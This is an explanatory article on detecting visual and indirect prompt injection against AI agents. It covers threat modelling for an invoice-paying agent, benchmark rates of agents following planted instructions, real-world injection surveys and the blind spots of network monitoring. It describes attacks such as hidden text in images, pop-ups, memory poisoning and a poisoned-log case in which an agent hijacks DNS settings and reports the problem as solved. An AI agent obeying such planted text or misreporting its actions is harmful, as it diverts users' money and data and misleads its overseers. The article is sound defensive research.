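# Detecting hostile instructions in the images, screens and content that AI agents read

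## How an agent comes to read an attacker's instructions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads inputs, takes actions and repeats this until it finishes a task, such as booking a flight, sorting a mailbox or paying a bill. It reads web pages, messages, files and images, many of them created by people the user has never met. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in the model's input so that the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. When the instructions are in an image or on the rendered screen, the attack is a visual prompt injection. One defence is a detector, a program or model that labels whether an input contains an injection.

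### One task from request to payment

Suppose an employee types, "Check the supplier's web page for their current bank details and pay this month's invoice." The model cannot open a page or move money itself, so the ordinary software around it, called the harness, does both. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, the application's code or the provider's servers run it, and the result goes back into the conversation.

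1. The harness sends the model the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's message and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call: open this address.
3. The harness fetches the page, and a browser renders it, running its scripts and laying out its text and images.
4. The harness converts the page into text, an image or both. This is the observation, meaning what the agent receives at one step.
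5. The harness sends the model the whole conversation again with the observation added. The model replies with another tool call: pay this amount to this account.
6. The harness makes the payment and reports the result. The loop ends when the model answers in words and asks for no further tool.

Text written by other people enters at step 4, and by step 5 it is in the same request as the employee's words. This text includes the account number, a customer's comment further down the page and the description attached to the logo. Nobody has broken into anything, and the harness has done what the employee asked.

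An agent can act on what it reads almost immediately. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model can open and read a page in one turn, receive a text list of its links and buttons, each with a reference tag, and click one in the next turn. Anthropic tells developers to treat everything a page supplies as untrusted. Some tools leave even less opportunity to check content before the model reads it. With web search, for example, the provider's servers normally run the search and pass the results to the model before the customer receives any response, so a detector in the customer's harness would see the results only after the model had received them.

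Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark of injection detectors for web agents, write the model's part of the loop as a function:

action = f(observation, user prompt, system prompt, history of earlier actions)

The attacker changes only what the agent observes, and this changes what the agent does. The damage can spread over several steps, because the first wrong action may lead to a page with more of the attacker's instructions. The invoice attack needs only one payment, but to take over a Reddit account by changing its email address, the agent must find the profile page and then submit the new address.

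### Why the model has no firm boundary

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solved that problem by keeping the command apart from the values, so the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model doesn't keep instructions and data apart in this way, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says it is very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

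Developers use markers to divide the text into roles, such as system, user and tool output, and train the model to rank them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes an authority level for every instruction, which the model is told to respect when instructions conflict. The ranking is learned behavior, and no built-in mechanism enforces it.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well the habit holds by looking inside several models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every marker, the probes could learn only the marker's effect. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. The probes gave text that the model had written as its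 own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when the markers were removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was inside user markers.

The most relevant test for agents uses text that reads like a user's request but arrives as tool output. In three of the models, the probes gave such text a 79 to 88% probability of being the user's and only a 9 to 18% probability of being tool output. This confusion, measured before the model had produced any tokens, also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most.

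*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for separating the two. Rewording the prompts and fine-tuning the models did not produce a model that was both reliable and useful. Ordinary models turn a word into the same numbers whether it appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the architecture to rotate the numbers for words in documents, so that they differ from those for instructions from the start.

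Training has still helped a good deal. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reports a test with attacks from professional red-teamers, people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Of the attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the newer Opus 5, before any additional safeguards. This is a large improvement, but some attacks still succeed, whereas a correctly parameterised database query reliably prevents SQL injection.

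### Permission to read, and who did the writing

Access controls determine whether an agent may open a mailbox, folder or website, but they don't track who wrote each sentence inside. The employee's agent is allowed to read the supplier's page, which may include a review written by a stranger.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. One owns or has taken over the website and can change anything on it. The other can only post there, like a seller who uploads a product photo or a forum member who leaves a comment. Posting can be enough for an attack. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), a security report from the browser company Brave, Chaikin and Sahib warn that a single Reddit comment could trigger actions at the user's bank or email provider, because the agent works with the user's own logins. The same-origin policy, a browser rule that keeps one site's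 code away from another site's data, offers no protection here because the agent moves between sites with the user's authority.

Much of what attackers plant sits in places like these. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 attacked pages, most of them built around injections found on real websites. The injection was in user-generated content on 9,960 pages, in the body of a shared document on 8,432, and in an email or other message on 3,654, together 57% of the collection. A list of approved websites would do little to stop an injection in a comment on an approved website.

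### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions into a chatbot to make it drop its content rules or reveal its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user places instructions in content the agent reads, and the user is usually the victim.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues argued that when an application retrieves outside text, processing that text resembles running a stranger's program. They demonstrated attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.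 They also built an early example with the instructions inside an image.

An attacker can leave instructions on a public page for a search to retrieve, email them directly to the victim's assistant, or trick users into copying them from a website and pasting them into the chat. The last route doesn't fit the definitions neatly, because the text comes through the user's own channel but the user did not write it.

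This difference affects where a defender needs to look. A filter on the chat box checks the employee's message and finds nothing wrong, but it never checks the supplier's page.

### What the model receives

"The page" can mean several things, depending on how the harness converts it.

| Observation | What it contains | How it can differ from what a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | The page's source code | Includes comments, hidden fields and attributes that the browser does not display |
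| Markdown | The page's text with simple marks for headings and links | Conversion can remove or alter content, including an injection |
| Accessibility tree | A simplified outline of the page, designed for assistive software such as screen readers | Can include labels and descriptions that do not appear on screen |
| Screenshot | The rendered page as pixels, sometimes with a numbered box around each clickable element | A model can read text too faint for a person to notice |
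| Image with caption | A picture plus a description that another model wrote | The caption can contain words that are nowhere in the picture |

An attacker can cause this kind of captioning error by altering the picture with an adversarial perturbation, a set of small pixel changes found by optimisation.

Chaikin and Sahib, researchers at Brave, showed that a model can follow instructions in an image that a person would easily miss. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. The researchers put instructions into an image as faint light blue text on a yellow background. Comet's assistant extracted the words and passed them to the model without separating them from the user's question, and the model treated them as commands. If the supplier's page had contained such an image, the employee could have looked it over and noticed nothing odd.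 A filter searching the page's text would also have missed the instructions, because they existed only as pixels.

So a detector has to examine the same form of the page that the model receives. The form can affect detection even when every version contains the injection. Chen and colleagues checked that each injection in their collection survived in every version of its page, then had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, look for injections in the HTML, the Markdown and the accessibility tree. Of the attacks it caught, it caught 18% in only one of the three.

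### What a detector reports

Two rates describe a detector's accuracy. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Liu and colleagues tested PromptArmor, a detector that asks the model GPT-4o whether a piece of text contains a malicious instruction, on forum comments and software issue reports. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

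| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an injection | 51 | 33 | 84 |
| Harmless | 2 | 804 | 806 |

The true positive rate is 51 out of 84 attacks, or 61%, and the false positive rate is 2 out of 806 harmless comments, or 0.25%. With only 84 attacks, the true positive rate is uncertain, and Liu and colleagues put its 95% confidence interval at roughly 50 to 71%. The false positive rate also depends on what counts as one input. The 806 comments came from 120 web pages, so two false alarms could interrupt the agent on 2 of the 120 pages, or 1.7%, which is nearly seven times the rate per comment.

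Some injections contain very little for a detector to find. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation fraudsters use on people, and that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss them. Detecting such an attack is like detecting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. For example, a message saying "Our bank details have changed" could come from a fraudster or an honest supplier.

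A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to say whether a page contained an injection and, separately, to carry out a task on that page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the detection test. Recognising an attack and resisting it are evidently different abilities, so the harness has to connect detection to what the agent does next.

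Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent stop using a website once a detector flags any observation from it. In Anthropic's browser tool, a flag prompts the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. The company concedes that this safeguard may not suit agents that run with no person watching. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, adds a second classifier that compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks the action if they don't match. In Anthropic's own tests, warnings alone reduced the success rate of attacks on the older Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. With both the warnings and the blocking classifier, no attack succeeded against Opus 5.

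According to an Anthropic help page, an attack can succeed only if the agent can read material from outside the user's trusted boundary and can take actions that harm the user. A detector addresses only the first condition. A harness can address the second by blocking payments to a new account until a person has confirmed the account by telephone, which would protect the employee's company even if the detector had missed the injection.

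## Threat modelling for agents that read images, screens and files

A threat model records who could attack a system, by what route, and what they could achieve. Suppose the employee's company now lets its agent process invoices without supervision. The agent reads a shared mailbox, opens attachments, looks things up on suppliers' websites, updates supplier records and schedules payments. Threat modelling for this agent takes six steps, each building on the lists from earlier steps.

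### 1. List every input and the form it arrives in

Emails, attachments and web pages come to mind first. Their form needs recording too, because "the invoice" may reach the model as text from a PDF, as a picture of each page or as a row of extracted fields. A good way to find the inputs is to record the complete requests that the harness sends to the model during a week of normal work, then account for every passage and picture in them. Several kinds are easy to miss:

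- **File metadata.** Photos and documents carry titles, author names and comments, and some parsers copy these into the model's input. According to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), one job applicant hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot photo.
- **Logs and error reports.** A web server's log includes the address each visitor requested and the browser name that the visitor's software supplied, so strangers can write to the log, and a security agent that summarises it will read their text. An accounting system that rejects an invoice may also quote the faulty field in its error message.
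- **Images in code repositories.** A coding agent may open the diagrams in a project's documentation and the screenshots in its bug reports.
- **The desktop.** An agent that works from screenshots receives notifications, other open windows and the wallpaper, and researchers have steered such agents with altered patches in a desktop background.
- **Stored memory.** Many agents save notes between tasks. A researcher's blog post, *We Need a Same-Origin Policy for AI Agents*, describes an attack that puts invented "successful experiences" into an agent's memory, which the agent then imitates in later tasks. By then the page that planted them may no longer exist.

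### 2. Name who can write to each input

A threat model should include the least trusted person who can put content into each input. For the shared mailbox, that is anyone who knows the address.

Where an attacker can place an injection on a website depends on whether they own the site or can only post there. An owner can use HTML comments, metadata and text that the browser never displays, or can serve one page to people and another to agents. A commenter, advertiser or seller usually gets a text box and perhaps space for an image, and the platform removes most code. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can supply only the picture in an advert or product listing on an otherwise trustworthy site, and can't change the site's buttons, the page's code or the agent's prompt. If an agent visits only reputable sites, pictures may be one of the few routes left to an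 attacker, whereas the open web has easier places to hide instructions.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured who writes injections. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Site operators had written 80.6% of them. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. Comments look more important when counting affected sites instead of injections, because an operator can repeat the same injection on thousands of pages. Users had posted injections on 81 of the 285 affected sites.

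Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. An attacker who has its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can calculate which pixel changes will produce a chosen response. Dai and colleagues assume this access, which is realistic for an agent built on an open-weight model because anyone can download the weights.

An attacker without the model's weights can still write ordinary words in an image, or develop an altered picture using one model and try it on another. *We Need a Same-Origin Policy for AI Agents* reports that altered product photos, made without access to GPT-4o's internals, got it to prefer the attacker's image 63% of the time. Success rates were lower on a simulated shopping page. Keeping the weights secret makes pixel-level attacks harder, but a threat model should still include them.

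### 3. Follow each conversion

A threat model can show the route of each input as a chain, such as "PDF, text layer, extracted fields, model" or "PDF, page image, smaller image, model", and list what could appear or disappear at each conversion.

Text extraction can expose words that no human reader sees. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1%. Some applicants matched the text colour to the background, while others used type about one point high. A recruiter would see a normal page, but the parser would pass on the hidden words. In a scanned invoice, by contrast, a vision-language model can read words that text extraction misses.

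**Rendering** can add text, because a page's scripts run at this stage. *Fooling AI Agents* (Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, 2026) describes a scam page that decoded some of its instructions in the browser after a delay, so a scan of the original source code could miss them.

Resizing can also reveal words, because an attacker can prepare an image whose text becomes legible only when the harness shrinks it. Captioning adds a description written by another model, including any mistakes the attacker has caused that model to make.

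The format in which a model receives a page also affects whether it follows instructions injected there. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing real injections. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received plain text, but fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Developers often reduce pages to plain text because it is shorter and cheaper to process, but this can remove signs that a passage came from a comment or a hidden element.

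Some injections never reach the model. Khodayari and colleagues also searched two databases of internet-connected servers, which brought their collection to 15,387 injections. Of these, 7,887 were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. A harness that forwards only the page would leave out all the injections in headers.

### 4. List the actions and data within reach

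A threat model should include everything that the agent's accounts and tools permit, even if the agent never needs it for its work. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks shown on the screen, uses two categories that make a practical starting point: unauthorised actions, such as changing a file or sending a message, and leaks of private data to someone outside.

The invoice agent can schedule payments, edit supplier records, send emails, open web addresses and save notes. It can read the whole mailbox, suppliers' bank details and prices, and anything on websites where its browser is logged in.

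Some of the most harmful actions look minor. Changing a supplier's account number to the attacker's moves no money that day, but every later payment to that supplier goes to the attacker. An agent can also leak data just by opening a web address that contains it.

### 5. Trace the paths from untrusted content to harm

In a simple harness, every tool remains available whatever the model has just read, so each outside input could lead to any harmful action. With nine outside inputs and five kinds of action, the invoice agent has 45 possible paths. A threat model usually needs to list only the worst action for each input, plus any paths that run from one task into another. For example, an email could lead the agent to save a false note about a supplier, then use that note when paying next month's invoice.

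An attack can do damage before it is complete. Cao and colleagues describe agents that carried out only part of the attacker's task, such as uploading a file outside the company but failing to delete the original.

Some attacks contain no instruction. In the résumé study, more than 90% of the hidden injections were data, such as lists of skills or invented experience. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a finding that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many hiring systems extract a résumé's contents into fields before scoring it, and a command may not fit any of those fields.

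Agents often process invoices, and an invoice can have a false account number in the "account number" field. A detector that looks for instructions will miss it because the number isn't an instruction. This is ordinary fraud rather than prompt injection, but the threat model should include it because the money is lost either way.

### 6. Rank the paths

A rough formula helps to put the paths in order:

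risk = chance that someone plants the content × chance that the agent acts on it × damage if it does

Nobody has precise numbers for most paths, so ratings such as "likely", "possible" and "unlikely" are more honest than percentages.

Unit 42 rates the severity of attacks on a four-level scale based on what the attacker wants. Low severity covers nuisances such as irrelevant output. Medium covers biased decisions, such as giving a job applicant an unfair advantage. High covers fraud and other direct financial gain, and critical covers destroyed data, leaked secrets and similar harm to whole systems. The scale is useful for sorting attacks, but a defender also has to consider what the agent can access. For example, an instruction to delete a database is rated critical even though it is harmless if the agent has no access to a database.

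The other two factors need evidence about how agents behave and what attackers do.

### How often agents have acted on what was on the screen

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) tested agents in two simulated environments, OSWorld for desktop tasks and VisualWebArena for websites. The agents used five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whenever there was room on the screen, the researchers added a pop-up that an experienced person would normally recognise and ignore. When a pop-up was present, 92.7% of the agents' actions in OSWorld and 73.1% in VisualWebArena were clicks on it. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference.

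The researchers discarded each click and let the task continue, so these figures measure how easily the pop-ups diverted an agent, not what would have happened on the attacker's page. Even so, the pop-ups often lowered task success. With GPT-4 Turbo working from screenshots and a text outline of the screen, success on 50 easy OSWorld tasks fell from 52% to 8%.

In the standard attack, the attacker knew what the user had asked for and could word the pop-up to match. When the attacker had to guess the request from other content on the screen, the click rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for GPT-4 Turbo with screenshots alone, and from 62.1% to 8.0% for GPT-4o in VisualWebArena. A generic virus warning worked 90.0% of the time on the GPT-4 Turbo agent but only 1.1% of the time on the GPT-4o agent.

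Attackers already have this advantage against the invoice agent, because anyone who writes to an accounts-payable address can guess that the agent will be processing an invoice.

Cao and colleagues followed attacks further, from the injection to the final harm. Their 306 test cases used working copies of five platforms, and the attackers needed no special access to any of them. On the shopping, travel and news sites the injection was a pop-up advert, while on the other two it came in a chat message or an email. The attacker knew nothing about the user's request or the agent's design. The March 2026 version of the paper gives these rates for attacks that the agent carried out in full:

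| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controls the whole computer** | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| **Controls a browser** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
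| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

Attempts were more common than completed attacks. On the three sites with pop-ups, every browser agent attempted at least 94% of the attacks.

The two groups in the table are hard to compare because they faced different test cases and only the computer-control agents had Anthropic's additional defences. The browser agents could also find the injected words in the page's HTML, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from the image on the screen.

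Cao and colleagues found that the user's task strongly affected how often an agent attempted an attack. Their agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 96.67% of the attacks when asked to reply to emails, but 16.67% when asked only to summarise them. They suggest that an instruction to send something is more plausible when the agent is already writing messages. By the same reasoning, an instruction to pay someone should be more dangerous for a payment agent than for a research assistant.

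These results come from older models. Newer models resist attacks better, as Anthropic's own comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 5 suggests. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for an agent built today, but the differences between tasks and attackers are still useful for ranking threats.

### What attackers have put on real websites

Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for phrases common in injections, used the Gemini model to separate suspicious text from articles about prompt injection, and checked the results by hand. Their April 2026 report describes pranks, attempts to promote businesses, messages meant to keep AI agents away, and a smaller number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

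Google gives no count behind that percentage, so it shows a trend but is little evidence of how common the attacks are. Most of the attacks were simple, and many appeared to be experiments by individual site owners. The archive leaves out most social media, where strangers can post on one another's pages.

Khodayari and colleagues found 9,676 affected pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about eight in a million. Of the 15,387 injections in their full collection, 8,469 were meant to make a model produce garbage, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt.

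*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes ten pages found in early 2026. Four had the injection in an HTML comment, four in text hidden by the page's styling and one in a metadata tag. Only one displayed the instructions openly. The aims included a $5,000 PayPal transfer, a donation to the attacker and the deletion of files, but Sewani names no victims. At least one case may have been a game, since the hidden text mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in hacking competitions.

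Nine of the ten injections would be effectively invisible in a screenshot, so an agent that reads only screenshots would probably never receive them. An agent that reads raw HTML could receive all ten.

The best evidence of attackers targeting agents' money comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026. One of the two campaigns it describes used a fake documentation page for programming software, which the attackers had pushed up the search results. Hidden text and metadata on the page contained instructions for the agent to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. Zscaler tested the page with its own agent, which had payment tools, no spending limit and no real money. Four of the 26 models tested made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

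The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments larger than the page requested, so those payments may have come from earlier scams. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, because it would avoid fraud alerts and fit within an agent's spending limit. If so, a limit on each payment would reduce the loss without preventing the attack.

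The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to treat the fake site as the official one. Two of the 26 models accepted it in at least one test. GPT-5.4 did so when it saw the fake site alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it saw the fake site alone. No model accepted the fake site when it also had the real one for comparison. An invoice agent can similarly compare an invoice with the supplier's existing record, as long as an attacker can't persuade it to edit the record first.

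**None of Forcepoint's ten payloads or Zscaler's two campaigns used an image to carry the instructions.** The closest example is a scam advert Unit 42 found, which contained 24 attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Some of the text was in an SVG file, an image format that stores its contents as code, and a script drew other parts onto the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-review system.

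This is weak evidence that image attacks are rare, because Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all searched for phrases in text, which can't find words in a photograph. Some reports also cover the same pages, so adding up their totals would count some attacks twice. The $5,000 PayPal page appears in both Unit 42's report and Forcepoint's, and one of the sites that Zscaler linked to its payment scam was already in Unit 42's.

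Attacks seem to be much more common where the writer benefits directly from the agent's decision. Hidden injections appeared in about one in a hundred résumés, compared with eight in a million web pages. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the web study counted only instructions and most of the résumé injections contained none. But even if only a tenth of the résumé injections contained instructions, that would be about a thousand résumés in a million. ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, told The Star that it finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. Invoice senders have a similar incentive, because they get paid if the agent wrongly approves a payment.

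### Checking the model against OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Published lists of threats can reveal gaps in a threat model. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, put prompt injection first in its 2025 Top 10 for LLM Applications. The entry covers indirect injection and instructions hidden in images. Another entry, Excessive Agency, is useful for checking step 4. It covers tools the agent doesn't need, permissions that are too broad, and important actions the agent can take without approval.

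OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, describes the consequences in more detail. Agent Goal Hijack covers attacks that replace the user's aim with the attacker's, and Tool Misuse and Exploitation covers harmful uses of tools the agent is allowed to use. Memory and Context Poisoning covers the corruption of saved notes. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers an easily overlooked path, in which the agent gives a convincing but false explanation to the person who approves its actions. For example, the invoice agent could tell the finance manager that the supplier has already confirmed its new account.

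MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. It arranges techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, which suits the paths from step 5. It has entries for indirect prompt injection, poisoning an agent's memory and sending data out through an agent's tools. A security team can use these names to record incidents the same way other organisations do. A company can't use OWASP or ATLAS to determine how likely an attack on its own agent is, because that depends on who can write to the agent's inputs and what the agent can do.

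### A completed threat table for the invoice agent

The ratings in the table apply to an agent that can pay invoices and edit supplier records without approval, and that keeps notes between tasks. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and a company with different tools would rank some rows differently.

| Rank | Input and its form | Who can write to it | Conversions | Worst result | Likelihood | Damage |
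|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice PDF, as extracted fields | Anyone with the email address | Parser reads visible and hidden text, then fills in fields | Agent pays a false account number | Likely | High |
| 2 | Email, as text | Anyone with the email address | Harness turns HTML into text | Agent changes a supplier's bank details, diverting later payments | Likely | High |
| 3 | Scanned or photographed invoice, as an image | Anyone with the email address | Harness resizes the image; vision-language model reads it | Agent follows written or pixel-level instructions to pay | Possible | High |
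| 4 | Website found by search, as HTML or text | Anyone who can publish a site | Harness extracts text, including hidden text and metadata | Agent accepts a fake supplier site or pays a false fee | Possible | High |
| 5 | Saved notes, as text | Anyone whose content the agent has summarised | Model writes a summary; harness loads it in later tasks | Agent applies a false payment rule to many invoices | Possible | High |
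| 6 | Supplier's website, as a screenshot | Supplier, advertisers, commenters, or an intruder | Browser renders the page; harness resizes the screenshot | Agent sends invoice data to an outsider | Possible | Medium |
| 7 | File names and metadata, as text | Anyone who can send a file | Parser copies them into the model's input | Agent approves an invoice it should have held | Possible | Medium |
| 8 | Accounting system's error message, as text | Anyone whose invoice the system quotes | System copies a faulty field into the message | Agent bypasses a failed check | Unlikely | Medium |
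| 9 | Rest of the desktop, as a screenshot | Staff, people who send them messages, and whoever made the wallpaper | Operating system draws the screen; harness resizes the screenshot | Agent takes an action unrelated to the invoice | Unlikely | Medium |

The first three rows all begin with an email from a stranger, but they need different checks. A detector for injected instructions might catch the second and, if it can read images, some cases of the third. It would not catch the first if the invoice simply gives a false account number. To catch that, the agent needs to compare the invoice with a supplier record that the sender cannot influence.

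## What network and endpoint monitoring can and cannot see

Most companies already monitor their networks and computers for malware, stolen passwords and leaked files. The company with the invoice agent probably has four kinds of tool:

- A firewall allows or blocks connections by address, port and protocol. A web gateway does the same for web traffic, and checks sites and downloads against lists of known bad ones.
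- Data loss prevention (DLP) searches outgoing data for patterns such as card numbers and confidentiality labels.
- Endpoint detection and response (EDR) runs on each computer. It records processes, files, network connections and system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system.
- A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from the other tools and from business applications, and looks for events that are suspicious in combination.

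### One injection, tool by tool

Suppose the agent works through a browser and reads screenshots, and an employee asks it to check a supplier's delivery terms. Someone has added a picture to the supplier's website, and text in the picture instructs any payment agent to change the supplier's account number and then open a web address that contains a list of unpaid invoices. The agent follows these instructions.

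1. The browser opens the page. The firewall records the two network addresses, the time and the amount of data, and the gateway adds the name of the site. The company buys from this supplier, so the site is on its approved list and staff visit it every week.
2. The picture downloads. A gateway that decrypts web traffic can scan the file, and it records a valid image with no malicious code. A gateway that doesn't decrypt records only an encrypted connection to the supplier's server.
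3. The harness sends a screenshot to the model. The network log shows another encrypted connection to the model provider, which the agent contacts hundreds of times a day. If DLP can examine this traffic, it may find prices and supplier names, which the company has agreed to send to this provider. Some DLP products can read text in pictures, but they look for confidential data, not for instructions.
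4. The model replies with a tool call, and the harness changes the account number. EDR records an approved agent using its usual browser to reach the accounting system. The agent starts no new program and writes no unusual file.
5. The accounting system logs the change under the employee's account. The login is valid, the account has permission to edit suppliers, and suppliers do sometimes change banks. The SIEM receives this entry along with all the others, and none of its rules matches.
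6. The agent opens the outside address. The firewall and gateway record a site that nobody at the company has visited before. This is the only unusual entry, but an agent that looks up suppliers visits new sites often.

None of these logs contains the text in the image, and an investigator who read them all would see an employee's agent doing mostly ordinary work.

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work at Uber, also notes that endpoint detection and response (EDR) records an agent writing a file, but not the prompt that led to it or the model's reasoning. That makes it hard to tell an agent saving a configuration file from one stealing credentials.

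*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company laptops, describes other gaps in network logs. A log of connections to a model provider doesn't identify the program that opened them. Laptops spend much of their time outside the company network, and a model that runs on the laptop creates no outside traffic. Encrypted Client Hello, now a published standard, can also hide the name of the server, although address lookups may still reveal it.

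### Why behavioural rules fit agents badly

EDR can catch malware that nobody has seen before, because malware tends to behave in recognisable ways. Kaspersky's *Practical attacks on corporate AI agents* (2026) lists some typical warning signs: mass searches for documents, starting the PowerShell scripting tool, opening stores of saved passwords, and an unknown application sending data to an outside server.

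A coding agent may routinely run scripts, read configuration files containing secrets and install software, so a rule against any of these actions would interrupt legitimate work. A defender also cannot list every forbidden request, because an attacker can word a request for passwords in thousands of ways and in many languages.

Kaspersky advises companies to send agents' prompts and tool calls to EDR and SIEM systems, which it sells. It therefore has a commercial interest in the remedy, but its account of the problem is about the limits of products like its own.

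One of Kaspersky's examples, taken from Microsoft, closely resembles the invoice agent. A finance agent checks suppliers' bank details through an outside service. The owner of the service changes the description that tells the agent how to use it, and the agent starts passing on data about unpaid invoices while still giving the user a normal answer. Each step is authorised, because the agent has the employee's permissions, the company has approved the service, and the agent contacts it in the usual way. Kaspersky could not tell whether the incident was real or hypothetical.

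Canale and Soulis measured how well simple behavioural rules detect agents. They ran 12 small agents and nine harmless programs five times each on a Windows workstation. Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins", which ran the same kind of script as an agent but contacted an ordinary web service instead of a model. One rule flagged any script-running program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell. It caught nine of the 12 agents, but also flagged four of the nine harmless programs, including all three twins. A broader rule, covering any kind of program, caught ten agents and flagged the same four harmless programs. It also flagged the workstation's own code editor and Windows Explorer.

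Both rules missed an agent that controlled a browser and never started a shell, which is how the invoice agent works.

Canale and Soulis got much better results by also identifying the service at the other end of the connection. Their detector flagged none of the harmless programs and caught all 12 agents in most runs. This method distinguishes agents from other software. Detecting an injection is harder because an approved agent is the same program, connected to the same model provider, before and after it reads the attacker's picture.

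### When security logs carry the attack

Security tools can even deliver an injection. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection against rogue agents, presented an attack it calls Ghostjacking at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026.

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes an attack on Cloudflare's web firewall that begins with a request the firewall correctly blocks. The firewall records the request word for word, including the attacker's instructions. When an analyst later asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent mistakes the instructions for a genuine finding, changes the company's domain settings to send its web and email traffic to the attacker, and reports the problem as solved. In Tenet's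 tests, the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

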